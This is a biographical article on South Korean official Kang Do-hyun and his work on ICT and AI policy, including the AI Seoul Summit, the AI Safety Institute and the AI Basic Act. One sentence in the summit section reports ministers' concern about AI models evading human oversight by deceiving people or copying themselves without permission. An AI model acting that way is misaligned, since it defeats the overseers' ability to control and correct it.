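# Kang Do-hyun: From Career ICT Official to South Korea's Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT

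## How did Kang Do-hyun rise through South Korea's ICT ministries?

Kang Do-hyun (강도현) is a former South Korean civil servant who spent about 30 years in the ministries responsible for information and communications technology (ICT), which in Korean government covers telecoms, the internet, software, data and artificial intelligence (AI). His last government post, from 26 February 2024 to 30 June 2025, was Second Vice Minister of Science and ICT, which put him in charge of that whole field. During his term, South Korea co-hosted the international AI Seoul Summit, opened a public institute for AI safety testing and passed the AI Basic Act, its general law on AI.

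Kang was a career official, not a politician or a computer scientist. He joined the government in the mid-1990s, when its main project was high-speed internet, and began working on AI about twenty years later. The Asia Business Daily's *Kang Dohyun Steps Down as 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT* quotes him telling younger colleagues at his retirement ceremony that he had been driving AI policy for "as long as ten years and as short as seven years". That dates his start to between 2015 and 2018. The article also treats his retirement as a landmark because he was in the first intake of the old Ministry of Information and Communication and stayed in the field until he retired as vice minister.

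### The examination, the ranks and the ministries

South Korea holds separate civil service entrance examinations for Grades 5, 7 and 9, with Grade 9 the lowest, according to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Recruitment in the Civil Service*. Those who pass the Grade 5 examination start as deputy directors, skipping the four grades below. In Kang's youth, this examination was called the "administrative examination". The government had dropped its educational and career requirements in 1973, and gave it its present name in 2011, according to *대한민국 공무원의 역사는 여기에서 시작된다*, the ministry's official history of civil service recruitment.

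A director, at Grade 4, ranks above a deputy director and runs a division. The next ranks are director general, who runs a bureau, and deputy minister, who heads an office made up of several bureaus. Since a reform in December 2005, directors general and deputy ministers have belonged to a Senior Civil Service that spans the whole government. The vice minister, whom the president appoints, ranks one step above a deputy minister, though the English titles can suggest otherwise. Ministries also fill some posts from director upwards by open competition that includes outsiders, as the Ministry of Personnel Management's *The civil service system of the Republic of Korea* describes. Kang took the older route, entering by examination and rising through the ranks.

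Kang served in the Ministry of Information and Communication, the Korea Communications Commission (KCC) and two successive science ministries, according to *Dohyun Kang*, the English biography on the website of Shin & Kim, the law firm he joined after leaving government. The government set up the Ministry of Information and Communication in 1994 and dissolved it on 28 February 2008, combining it with the broadcasting commission to form the KCC, a regulator. Responsibility for the ICT industry and postal services went to the Ministry of Knowledge Economy. In 2013 a new Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning combined ICT and science policy, and in July 2017 the present Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) replaced it.

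### From the first intake to division head

Kang studied diplomacy at Seoul National University from 1988 to 1995 and passed the 38th administrative examination in 1994. *강도현*, the Korean biography from the firm Shin & Kim, gives these dates and places him in the first group of deputy directors at the new Ministry of Information and Communication.

OECD's *Dohyun Kang*, a speaker's biography from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, dates his entry into the civil service to 1994, whereas The Asia Business Daily reports that he joined the ministry in 1995. These dates can both be right if the first refers to the civil service examination and the second to the start of work. Under the Ministry of Personnel Management's current Grade 5 procedure, a successful candidate registers, serves on probation, trains in a ministry and receives a placement before becoming a regular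 official. If the procedure was similar in the 1990s, a student who passed in 1994 is unlikely to have started work at a ministry before 1995, the year Kang graduated. So 1994 is the better date for the examination and 1995 for the start of work. The later date also fits the "30 years" that the newspaper counted to his retirement in June 2025.

Kang's first named post on record is head of the ministry's "ubiquitous" team. "Ubiquitous" was the fashionable term in the 2000s for putting networked computers into everyday objects and places so that people could use them anywhere. Lim Hye-sun, a reporter who profiled Kang in 2022, listed the post without a date (Lim, in *Transition Team Belatedly Dispatches 'ICT Expert' Kang Dohyun*), but Kang must have held it before February 2008, when the ministry ceased to exist. The biographies give no job title for the KCC years that followed.

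Kang also studied twice while in government service, and the biographies conflict most sharply over his degrees. They agree that he finished a master's degree in Colorado in 2005 and left a graduate programme in technology, management, economics and policy at Seoul National University in 2013. The OECD's biography lists a master's in law from Colorado State University and a doctorate from Seoul, and refers to him throughout as "Dr. Kang". Both of Shin & Kim's biographies list a master's in information and communication engineering from the University of Colorado, a different institution, and say he completed only the doctoral coursework at Seoul.

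The law firm's account is more believable. A firm that sells legal advice has good reason to advertise an adviser's law degree or doctorate, but it claims neither for Kang. Its Korean text uses the word *suryo* (수료), meaning completion of a course of study, which Korean CVs distinguish from earning the degree. A translator could easily have turned that into a doctorate. Mistranslation doesn't explain the discrepancy over the two Colorado universities, where the case for the firm's version rests on its later date and the agreement between its Korean and English texts. That agreement is not independent confirmation, since Kang probably supplied the details for all three texts.

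By 2015 Kang was a director. According to the OECD's biography, he ran the Software Policy Division and then the ICT Policy Coordination Division in 2015 and 2016, and Lim's profile confirms the second post. The "K-ICT" strategy of those years aimed for 8% growth in the ICT industry. According to *The Republic of Korea's ICT Journey*, a timeline from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, one of the strategy's goals was to bring two state-funded research projects to market by 2018: Exobrain, which worked on language, and DeepView, which worked on images. Both would be considered AI today, though officials classified them as "intelligent software". Kang very likely had this work in mind when he counted back ten years at his retirement, although nothing on record ties him to either project.

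### Three posts in two years

The biographies do not cover 2017. For 2018 and 2019, the law firm lists three posts without dating them separately: deputy head of the Intelligent Information Society Promotion Bureau, head of the regional post office for Jeonnam (South Jeolla province, in the far south-west), and director general for software policy. The software policy post probably came last, because the OECD's biography groups it with the director general posts that Kang held from 2019.

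"Intelligent information society" was the government's phrase for an economy and public life reshaped by AI and data. It became common after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. Kang's "ten years" of AI policy may have begun in the software division, but his "seven years" seem to have begun in this bureau, the first unit he helped lead that worked mainly on AI.

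Kang's post office job was probably a normal step in his career, though it looks like an odd detour, or even a demotion, for a software specialist. The postal service belongs to the same ministry, and heading a regional office gives a rising official experience of running a large organisation. Jeong Chang-rim, who later held the same job, had also entered government through the 38th administrative examination, according to Yoon's *Jeong Chang-rim, New Head of Jeonnam Postal Service Office*. Two men from one examination year are thin evidence, but they suggest that the posting was an ordinary rotation.

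### Director general for AI policy

In 2019 Kang took over MSIT's AI policy bureau. OECD's *Kyunghee Song*, the biography of a later head of the bureau, dates Song's move there to January 2021. Kang had spent part of 2019 in software policy, so he must have led AI policy for well under two years. Three government documents on AI came out during or near that time.

The first was the national AI strategy of 17 December 2019. All ministries issued it jointly, with 100 tasks under nine strategies in three areas, according to Shin & Kim's *정부 전 부처 합동 '인공지능(AI) 국가전략' 발표* (2019), a client briefing from the firm that Kang joined six years later. Most of the strategy aimed at growth. The government promised to open all public data, develop new kinds of AI chips and create an investment fund for AI start-ups. Under regulatory reform, it promised "negative" regulation of AI, which lets companies do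 whatever the law does not expressly forbid, and planned to prepare a basic law on AI. Such a law was therefore official policy five years before the AI Basic Act passed in 2024, and Kang's bureau was the natural place in MSIT to look after it.

It is unclear how much of the strategy was Kang's own work. He had joined the bureau recently, perhaps only a few months earlier, and the push for the strategy came from far above him. The Government of Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) reprints President Moon Jae-in's speech that autumn to a conference of AI developers, in which Moon described AI as approaching "as a new civilization". A director general usually gathers contributions to such a document from other ministries and reconciles them. This work can shape the result considerably, but it is seldom credited by name.

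The second document, a set of AI ethics standards that MSIT and a state research institute for information policy announced on 23 December 2020, falls more squarely within his time. Its three principles are respect for human dignity, the public good, and keeping AI a tool that serves its human purpose. Ten requirements follow from these, including privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. Accountability here means defining who is responsible for what among designers, developers, providers and users. According to Han's *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*, a research group began work in April 2020, the ministry published a draft on 27 November, and public hearings followed. The standards were non-binding guidance, which the ministry planned to follow with teaching programmes and checklists for developers and users.

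As far as the dates show, Kang was the responsible director general when all of this happened. However, Han quoted only the minister, Choi Ki-young, and the OECD's *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, an entry in the organisation's register of national AI policies, credits the ministry as a whole. The standards can fairly be called a product of the policy area Kang ran, but there is not enough evidence to credit them to him personally.

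A day later, the ministries concerned (관계부처 합동) jointly released *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a legislative plan with 30 tasks for revising laws and regulations to suit AI. The ministries cited forecasts that AI would add 13 to 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, but also warned of unfair algorithms, wider social gaps and upheaval in employment. They gave the example of Amazon's recruiting software, which had shown bias by sex.

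Together, the three documents promised light regulation for companies and protection for the public. In *A Tough Balancing Act*, an academic study of Korean AI governance, Park argues that trying to promote AI and keep it safe at the same time led to "confusion and, in some cases, incongruity" in the country's rules. This tension began with a strategy that promised negative regulation and a basic law under one heading, and Kang was still dealing with it as vice minister.

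### From the transition committee to the Office of ICT Policy

After his AI policy post, Kang became director general for ICT policy, which had a wider brief. Lim's profile shows him still in the job in March 2022, which matches the law firm's dates, so the OECD's biography is too early in ending his years as a director general in 2021.

That month the conservative president-elect, Yoon Suk-yeol, was preparing to take over from Moon, a liberal. A Korean president-elect forms a transition committee to draw up the new government's programme, and ministries lend it officials. MSIT sent Kang to the committee's science, technology and education division, where he was to help set the main ICT tasks. Lim, who reported the move on 23 March, called it belated. At about the same time, the committee transferred a KCC official from its welfare division to Kang's new division. Evidently the committee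 had started work with too few people who knew ICT.

Yoon's government later adopted 110 "national tasks". *新정부 ICT 및 과학기술 분야 국정과제 분석* (홍, 홍 and 심, 2022), an analysis from the state research institute ETRI, counts ten core tasks concerning ICT and science, compared with four under Moon and seven under his predecessor, Park Geun-hye. Kang was well placed to influence that list, but Lim could report only what Kang's colleagues expected of him, and no public account describes what he contributed.

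The secondment did not hurt Kang's career. On 3 June 2022 Yoon promoted Park Yoon-kyu, head of MSIT's Office of ICT Policy, to Second Vice Minister, and in August Kang succeeded him as head of the office. Park had passed the administrative examination in 1993, one year before Kang, and had then worked in the Ministry of Information and Communication, the KCC, the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning and MSIT, according to Lim, in *[Profile] Park Yoon-kyu, Director of Information and Communication Policy*. Kang's career followed almost the same steps. His rise therefore looks more like the normal progress of a successful ICT official than the discovery of an AI expert. His generation happened to reach the top as AI became the ministry's main concern.

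As head of the office, with the rank of deputy minister, Kang was responsible for AI, software and data, and for newer industries such as AI chips, blockchain and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The government announced its National Digital Strategy in September 2022, only weeks after his promotion, so much of the drafting must have happened while he was still a director general or away at the transition committee. The Digital Bill of Rights, a charter of principles for life in a digital society, followed in September 2023, after he had led the office for a year.

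The case that Kang played a personal role is somewhat stronger for the second of these, the charter of digital rights. The OECD's biography, which dates from soon after the strategy came out, describes him as "focusing on promoting rights-oriented digital transformation" as a follow-up to it, and one would expect such work to produce a charter of this kind. But the phrase only describes an assignment, in a text that Kang or his ministry probably supplied, and doesn't show that he wrote the charter. Five months after the charter appeared, Yoon promoted him to Second Vice Minister, the same step that Park had taken from the same office.

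## How did he become Second Vice Minister, and what did the job cover?

Kang's promotion was one of three senior appointments President Yoon made at MSIT on 23 February 2024. Yoon replaced both vice ministers and the head of the Science and Technology Innovation Headquarters, a vice-ministerial post that deals with research budgets. The changes took effect on 26 February.

A senior official in the presidential office explained the replacements by telephone the day before, saying that the ministry as a whole needed reform, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon to Simultaneously Replace 1st and 2nd Vice Ministers*. Concerns about science seem to have mattered more than concerns about ICT. Yoon had told a television interviewer on 7 February that he hoped people would remember him for developing science and technology, and on 16 February he had called for changes to the national research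 system. The official named no particular failing in ICT policy, so Kang's post probably opened up because of problems on the science side of the ministry.

The presidential office said it expected Kang to respond quickly to changing technology and show "a strong reform will" in AI, digital transformation, the telecoms market and cybersecurity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Overhauls Ministry of Science and ICT*. Governments say similar things about most appointees, so a 2020 staff survey is more informative. Employees of the ministry and its affiliated institutions picked Kang as an outstanding manager while he was running AI policy. This is evidence of how he treated subordinates, but not of whether his policies worked.

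All three appointees came from inside the ministry, although Ryu Kwang-jun, the new head of the innovation headquarters, had started his career in the finance ministry.

### What a vice minister decides

The three men's first speeches indicate fairly well who did what. Lee Chang-yoon, the new First Vice Minister, spoke about basic research and scientific talent, and Ryu spoke about merging small research projects into larger ones. Kang spoke about AI, competition between telecoms companies, radio spectrum, satellite communications and cybersecurity, according to The Asia Business Daily.

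On paper, a vice minister has little power of his own. Under the English text of the *Government Organization Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 1996), the minister runs the ministry and supervises its officials, while a vice minister helps with both tasks and stands in when the minister is absent. The president directs the ministers and can suspend or cancel a minister's order that is illegal or unreasonable. Parliament has amended the Act many times since, but the version listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2020) still has articles on the authority of agency heads and on the president's supervision.

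The 1996 text also allows a ministry to delegate part of its work to its "auxiliary organs", a term that includes vice ministers. Which matters Kang could decide himself therefore depended on what the minister delegated to him, and he had not necessarily made the decisions he announced.

### An orthodox successor

The post of Second Vice Minister traditionally goes to one of the ministry's senior ICT officials. Lim reported in *ICT Management to be Handled by 2nd Vice Minister* that Yoon's new government came close to breaking that custom in May 2022. One candidate was Song Sang-hoon, a bureau-level official who had joined in 1997 through a special recruitment of people with doctorates. Nobody had ever gone straight from that level to vice minister, and Song's seniority put him five or six examination years behind the First Vice Minister of the time.

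Examination years matter because senior officials customarily resign when the government promotes their juniors past them. Lim, in *Yoon Administration Deputy Minister Missing from Announcement*, described how the rumours unsettled the ministry's senior staff, some of whom might have had to leave. Song turned the job down, speculation shifted to an outsider from the finance ministry, and Yoon finally chose an insider, Park Yoon-kyu.

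After that, Kang's promotion from Park's old office was unsurprising. Park's own predecessor, Cho Kyung-sik, had taken a less direct path. He passed the examination in 1990 and worked in the same succession of ICT bodies, but then became secretary-general of the KCC, auditor of the educational broadcaster EBS and digital innovation secretary to the president, according to Joselgina, in *[Profile] Jo Kyung-sik, 2nd Vice Minister of Science and ICT*. He moved from the presidential office to the vice ministry. Park had also worked near the president, in the cybersecurity section of the National Security Office, according to Lim's profile of him. Kang's closest equivalent was his secondment to Yoon's transition committee, so his career was the most concentrated in the ministry of the three.

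### Cybersecurity, handsets and satellites

Straight after taking his oath, Kang made a mostly symbolic visit to the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and its response centre, which monitors hacking, ransomware and fraudulent text messages around the clock. "Above all, cyber safety must be guaranteed for digital development," he told the staff on duty, according to a ministry announcement quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *New 2nd Vice Minister of MSIT Inspects Cybersecurity System*. Fourteen months later, Kang answered questions in parliament about a breach at one of the country's three mobile carriers.

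He gave a fuller account of his telecoms work at a press briefing on 2 April 2024. He hoped the National Assembly would pass several digital bills that year, including one to abolish the Device Distribution Act, which limited the subsidies carriers and shops could offer on handsets. The case for abolition was that sellers would compete harder on price. Another bill would have lifted the Software Promotion Act's restrictions on large companies.

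MSIT shared responsibility for the handset issue with the regulator, the KCC, and the two had recently formed a consultative body. Kang said his ministry had proposed it and the KCC had "readily agreed". He called the KCC a "friend", promised a hotline to its vice chairman and said the two would take a common position to persuade the Assembly to abolish the Act. At his inauguration he had talked of breaking down barriers between ministries, and this cooperation was an early, modest example. He also said the two sides' views had turned out to be "just somewhat different, not polarized", which suggests that officials had expected a wider gap.

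Starlink, the American satellite internet service, was waiting for approval to operate in South Korea. The ministry was reportedly still checking technical matters such as the strength of Starlink's radio signals, and Kang apologised that the work was "not progressing as quickly as expected". The Asia Business Daily's *Kang Dohyun, Vice Minister of Science and ICT*, which reported the briefing, gives no target date for a decision.

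### The dispute over LINE

Five weeks later, Kang gave the government's first official briefing on LINE, a messaging app widely used in Japan. The South Korean internet company Naver had built up LINE over 13 years. By 2024, the Tokyo company LY Corporation operated the app. A Holdings, owned equally by Naver and the Japanese group SoftBank, held 64.5% of LY.

The trouble began with a large data breach in October 2023. On 5 March 2024 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gave LY "administrative guidance", a written official request, to protect the secrecy of its users' communications and prevent another leak. The ministry announced the request in *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Protection of secrecy of communications and Cyber Security* (2024), and on 16 April it demanded quicker action in *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Rigorous Protection of Secrecy of Communications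 and Cybersecurity* (2024). It had also asked LY to review its capital relationship with Naver. On 8 May LY's president said that Naver and SoftBank were discussing their shareholdings on the premise that SoftBank would take a majority.

Many South Koreans saw a foreign government pushing a Korean company out of its own business, and they thought their own government was standing by. MSIT had said little except that it was consulting Naver closely. The Asia Business Daily's *Amid 'Line Incident' Controversy* called the response belated and quoted two professors who wanted a stronger one. Kim Yonghee of Soongsil University accepted that a government is limited in what it can say about a deal between private companies, but thought Seoul should send as clear a message as Tokyo had. Wi Jeonghyun of Chung-Ang University warned that other countries might make the same demand of Korean companies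 if Seoul didn't challenge this one.

Kang answered the criticism on 10 May. According to Daum's *Gov't to support Naver if it maintains stake in Line*, he said the government had respected Naver's position and waited for it to decide according to its long-term strategy. He said the government had confirmed that Japan's instructions did not specifically require Naver to sell, but it regretted that people saw them as pressure to do so. Dayton Daily News quotes his warning: "We will respond sternly and strongly to any discriminatory measures taken against our companies." If Naver kept its stake, the ministry would help it strengthen security.

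His reading of the guidance was correct but narrow. When a regulator asks a company to review its capital ties with a shareholder, everyone understands that a sale would satisfy it, even if the request doesn't mention one. Kang also pointed out that, judging by the make-up of LY's board, SoftBank had controlled the company's management since 2019, as Jie (2024) reported in *Science Ministry expresses regret over Japan’s pressure on Naver*. This was useful context, but it did little to support the argument that Naver had something to defend. Yoon had made better relations with Japan a priority, which may explain why the briefing took a firm line on hypothetical discrimination but was mild about Tokyo's actual conduct.

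On the same day, Kang and a vice foreign minister became co-chairs of a new council on AI and digital diplomacy. When asked whether the council was a reaction to LINE, Kang said it was not, but that it could discuss such matters if necessary.

The presidential office soon took over. On 13 May its director of national policy, Sung Tae-yoon, gave his own briefing and promised Naver "maximum support" (Lee and Lee, 2024, *Korean government vows stern response to Tokyo’s pressure on Naver*). Two days later, KED Global's *Naver to submit remedies to Japan without A Holdings stake sale* (2024) reported that LY was not expected to propose a sale of Naver's stake in its reply to the Japanese ministry. Pressure from Seoul may have contributed to that, but Kang's part in it cannot be separated from the president's.

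### Stage X and the fourth mobile carrier

At his inauguration, Kang promised to help new telecoms companies establish themselves, but within four months he announced the end of the only one expected to enter the market.

Three carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, had long dominated the South Korean market, and the government had tried seven times to bring in a fourth. The eighth attempt used spectrum at 28 gigahertz, a band for very fast 5G service. The ministry had cancelled KT's and LG Uplus's rights to the band in 2022 because they had built too few base stations. Park Yoon-kyu, then vice minister, presented that decision, and Cha reported it in *5G 28GHz Base Station Deployment Lagging*. Stage X, a consortium led by the small mobile company Stage Five, won the new auction in early 2024 with a bid of 430.1 billion won ($312.8 million).

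On 14 June Kang said that the ministry would cancel the award. He called the decision "very regrettable" and promised to re-examine the whole auction process before deciding whether to hold another, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to revoke license of new mobile carrier Stage X* (2024).

The ministry's main ground for the cancellation was unpaid capital. Stage X had stated capital of 205 billion won in its application, and the ministry held that the full sum was due by 7 May, when the company submitted its documents. The company register still showed 10 million won on the day before Kang's briefing. Of the six main shareholders, only Stage Five had paid anything, and it had paid only part. The ministry had asked three times for proof of payment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Cancels StageX 4th Telecom License*, and Stage X had replied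 that the investment would follow once it had secured its status as a carrier.

The Asia Business Daily's *Stage X "Four Shareholders Paid Capital"* reports that Stage X disputed both the count and the deadline. The company said four investors had helped pay the first 43 billion won of the spectrum fee, one of them through convertible bonds. More importantly, it argued that the 205 billion won was due only after the ministry had approved the allocation, and that it had not changed its financing plan since submitting it in December 2023 and supplementing it in January.

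The ministry held a hearing on 27 June under an outside lawyer, Song Do-young, who concluded that Stage X had not met the mandatory requirements of the Radio Waves Act and that cancellation was appropriate. Lee reports in *Gov't hangs up on Stage X's bid to become fourth mobile carrier* that the ministry made the cancellation final on 31 July and refunded the 43.1 billion won the company had paid, while Stage X considered going to court.

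The ministry has the stronger legal case, since the one outside reviewer agreed with it. But if Stage X's account of its plan is accurate, officials had known since the winter that the consortium meant to raise most of its capital after winning, and they let it bid anyway. Kang's promise to review the process was sensible, and also a tacit admission that the ministry should have found the problem sooner.

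### The SK Telecom breach

The last of the three episodes, a hack that exposed SIM card data at SK Telecom, came to light in April 2025. Customers who wanted to leave the company faced fees for ending their contracts early. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 April, lawmakers argued that SK Telecom should waive the fees because the breach was its fault. Its chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, would not commit to doing so.

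Neither would Kang, who said that the ministry would examine the matter "strictly from a legal perspective without considering any specific company" and that the answer would also depend on the investigation, as The Asia Business Daily reported. The committee's chairwoman, Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party, found this inconsistent. In remarks quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Seeks Chey Taewon's Testimony to Hear SKT's Stance*, she said that both Kang and Ryu had acknowledged SK Telecom's responsibility and asked why the customers should pay. The committee then summoned the chairman of the parent company, SK Group.

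Minister Yoo Sang-im, not Kang, was handling the decision. Yoo had commissioned opinions from several law firms that morning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Yoo Sangim Requests Legal Review on SK Telecom Termination Penalty Waiver*. On 8 May he told the committee that legal fault depended on the current state of security technology as well as on intent and negligence. Ryu estimated at the same hearing that a waiver could cost up to 7 trillion won ($5 billion), counting three years of lost revenue from as many as five million departing customers (Kim, 2025, *SK Telecom could lose up to $5 billion*).

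Criticism of the ministry grew harsher on 19 May, after investigators reported malware on another server and a possible leak of the numbers that identify individual phones. Lawmakers from two parties called the government's response incompetent and accused the ministry of "a serious dereliction of duty". They demanded Yoo's resignation, not Kang's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Democratic and Innovation Parties*.

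The final ruling came on 4 July, four days after Kang left office. Investigators found SK Telecom negligent, and the government ruled that it must not charge cancellation fees, as Daum's *SK Telecom ordered to waive cancellation fees after data breach* reported. The lawmakers got the result they had wanted in April, but it rested on findings that did not exist then, which is a fair defence of Kang's caution. SK Telecom agreed to waive the fees for anyone who cancelled between 19 April and 14 July, according to Daum's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*. This covered people who had already left, but customers who had stayed because of the fees had only ten days after the ruling to cancel.

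## What did he do and say about AI as vice minister?

Kang set out an agenda for AI on his first day as vice minister. In his inaugural speech on 26 February 2024, he said generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could bring the economy more than 300 trillion won (about $220 billion) a year if South Korea applied it successfully. He also said the summit in Seoul that May would produce a "Seoul Declaration" expressing the country's policy vision. The Asia Business Daily's report of the speech gives no source for the 300 trillion won figure, so it is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

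On 5 March he met AI executives at a language-model company in Seoul, his first AI visit in the job. He told them that the government could not claim to lead in innovative technology, but that it would "firmly back you from behind". According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry*, the incoming head of the internet company Kakao asked for help with data centres and graphics processing units (GPUs), the costly chips that train and run most AI models. LG's head of AI research wanted tax credits, and two smaller companies wanted looser rules. Kang promised to take bold policies to the other ministries and make South Korea a "G3" country in AI, one of the world's top three.

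At his press briefing on 2 April, he said he wanted South Korea to "go beyond participation and take a central role" in international talks on AI's side effects. He focused on electricity, saying "the current AI ecosystem is not sustainable" because running it used too much power. He proposed a new generation of low-power AI chips, a field in which he thought Korean companies could keep up, so his environmental argument also promoted Korean hardware.

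Two weeks later, on 16 April, the ministry held the first meeting of a legal subcommittee under the government's top advisory council on AI. Its 20 members came from universities, law firms and industry. A Yonsei University professor explained the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI uses into four levels of risk and bans those at the highest level. Participants argued that South Korea, unlike the EU, had its own AI industry to protect and needed different rules. Some wanted the National Assembly to pass the pending AI Basic Act before its session ended. Kang's remarks were more general. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* quotes him as hoping the group would help companies respond to global norms and suggest a direction for Korean regulation. The Assembly's term ended in May without a vote on the bill, and lawmakers had to start again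 with new ones.

### The AI Seoul Summit

Preparations for the summit began under Kang's predecessor, Park Yoon-kyu, who convened an expert group on 16 February, ten days before Kang took over, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms*. By April, Kang said, the Korean side was consulting the British co-hosts once a week. He described the event as an opportunity to raise South Korea's status.

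The summit followed one that Britain had held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 21 May President Yoon and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online session at which the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The same leaders agreed to work towards an international network for the science of AI safety. Possible steps included sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents and creating tests together, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* also lists safety commitments by companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East among the results.

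Kang's superior, Lee Jong-ho, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, hosted an in-person meeting of ministers the next day (UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*). The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued by 27 countries and the EU, was more specific about danger. It classes any model that could meaningfully help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons as a severe risk. It also covers models able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, but committed only to an "ambition" of having proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

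South Korea influenced the summit most clearly through the agenda, which added innovation and inclusivity to safety. Some critics thought this diluted what had made the Bletchley summit distinctive. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, found some merit in the criticism but counted the planned network and the growing number of national safety institutes as real results.

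Kang had little to do with presenting any of this. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of the National Security Office, explained the agenda to reporters beforehand (Son, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*). Yoon and Lee then took the leading roles, and CSIS's account does not mention Kang. The evidence supports only an unspecified role for him in the last three months of preparation. The ministers' statement does encourage companies to use "low-power AI chips", which he had called for seven weeks earlier, but any negotiator from a country with South Korea's chip industry would have wanted that line included.

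### The July 2024 interview

Kang gave his fullest account of his views on AI in an interview of nearly an hour with the regulatory news service MLex, published on 16 July as *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex* (Choonsik Yoo, 2024). He wanted the new Assembly to pass an AI law as early as possible because the government needed a legal basis for its policies. He described it as "basically a law for the promotion of innovative policies", with a "minimum amount of regulation", and denied that it would be "a law for regulation" or anything like the EU's rules.

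Kang dismissed as meaningless the question of whether South Korea would end up closer to the American or the European model. He said the country should build a system that suited its own circumstances, which included an unusually complete mix of advanced chip makers, developers of home-grown models, varied industries that could use AI, and a public quick to take up new technology. He described the government's position as a balance between encouraging innovation and protecting users and others affected by AI. He did not accept that helping industry would weaken risk management.

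Supervision would be decentralised. A presidential committee would make the main decisions after review and coordination, and existing agencies would continue their existing work. Choonsik Yoo compared this to the British approach, though Kang did not.

Kang was cautious about creating a world body for AI. President Yoon had proposed one under the United Nations, which Kang called a valid ultimate goal. For the time being, he preferred to work through the G7, the G20, the OECD, the UN and specialised forums until governments better understood what a new body would do and what AI's benefits and threats were. He said they might eventually conclude that "we really need to create a new global agency". He also saw South Korea as a bridge between the countries that lead in AI and those without systems of their own.

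Kang named three technical obstacles to further progress, all concerning efficiency: algorithms that had grown too heavy, chip designs nearing their limits, and the demand for electricity. In the published interview, he did not mention people losing control of advanced AI, although the ministers in Seoul had addressed the possibility less than two months earlier. One interview isn't enough to show that he had no view on it, and his ministry did take up the subject.

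### The AI Safety Institute

After the ministers' session on 22 May, Lee Jong-ho announced that the government would open the AI Safety Institute at ETRI, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Kang visited ETRI on 11 June, partly to discuss research on AI safety. His quoted remarks there, in The Asia Business Daily's *"Do Not Fear Failure," Vice Minister Kang Dohyun Reviews AI*, were about competitiveness and daring research. In the July interview, he said the government aimed to set up the institute by the end of the year.

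It opened on 27 November, about five weeks before that deadline, in Pangyo, south of Seoul. By then Yoo Sang-im had succeeded Lee as minister. The institute's job is to lead national research on AI risks, including misuse and loss of control, and to connect the companies, universities and other researchers studying those risks. Its first head, the information security professor Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would help companies reduce risks that could hold back their competitiveness, "rather than working as a regulatory body". Twenty-four companies, universities and other bodies joined a consortium for research, policy and evaluation.

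Kim had also discussed with European officials how Korean companies that complied with Korean AI law might be exempted from rules in the European market, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The institute would also join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI gives different answers to the same question in different languages. The article does not mention Kang.

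In January 2025, Kang represented South Korea at a meeting with South-East Asian digital ministers in Bangkok. His programme included talks with the United States and Japan on the network of safety institutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Accelerates Support for ASEAN AI Computing Infrastructure*. The main item was a five-year, $30 million cooperation project, under which Indonesia would get a computing facility running on Korean AI chips. The project put into practice the "bridge" he had described in July and gave Korean chipmakers a chance to show their products abroad.

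### How the AI Basic Act passed

Kang's government needed opposition votes to pass the AI Basic Act, because opposition parties had won control of the Assembly in April 2024. On 24 September he answered questions at a committee's public hearing on AI and digital inclusion. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Minister Kang Dohyun Speaking at the Public Hearing on the AI* is a captioned photograph of his testimony and does not include what he told the lawmakers.

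Lawmakers in a subcommittee made the decisive changes in November. They merged 19 bills into one and, after companies complained of excessive regulation, left out a category of "prohibited AI" (The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'*). They also added a clause letting the science minister investigate companies, which they dealt with in a single day, 21 November. The Asia Business Daily's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed* reported criticism that they had acted hastily, while some lawmakers' offices complained of overload from constant hearings and sittings.

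The full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December, three weeks after Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law. It took effect on 22 January 2026, almost seven months after Kang left office.

### What the Act requires

Much of the Act promotes the industry, as Kang had said it would. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed support for research, training data and AI data centres when the Act passed. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute includes articles on a national master plan, a national AI committee, a policy centre and the AI Safety Institute. The Act gave the institute a legal basis a month after it opened.

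Companies also have duties, according to *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The heaviest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect people's safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. A provider must check in advance whether its system qualifies, tell users if it does, manage the risks and arrange human supervision. It must also try to assess the effects on people's rights.

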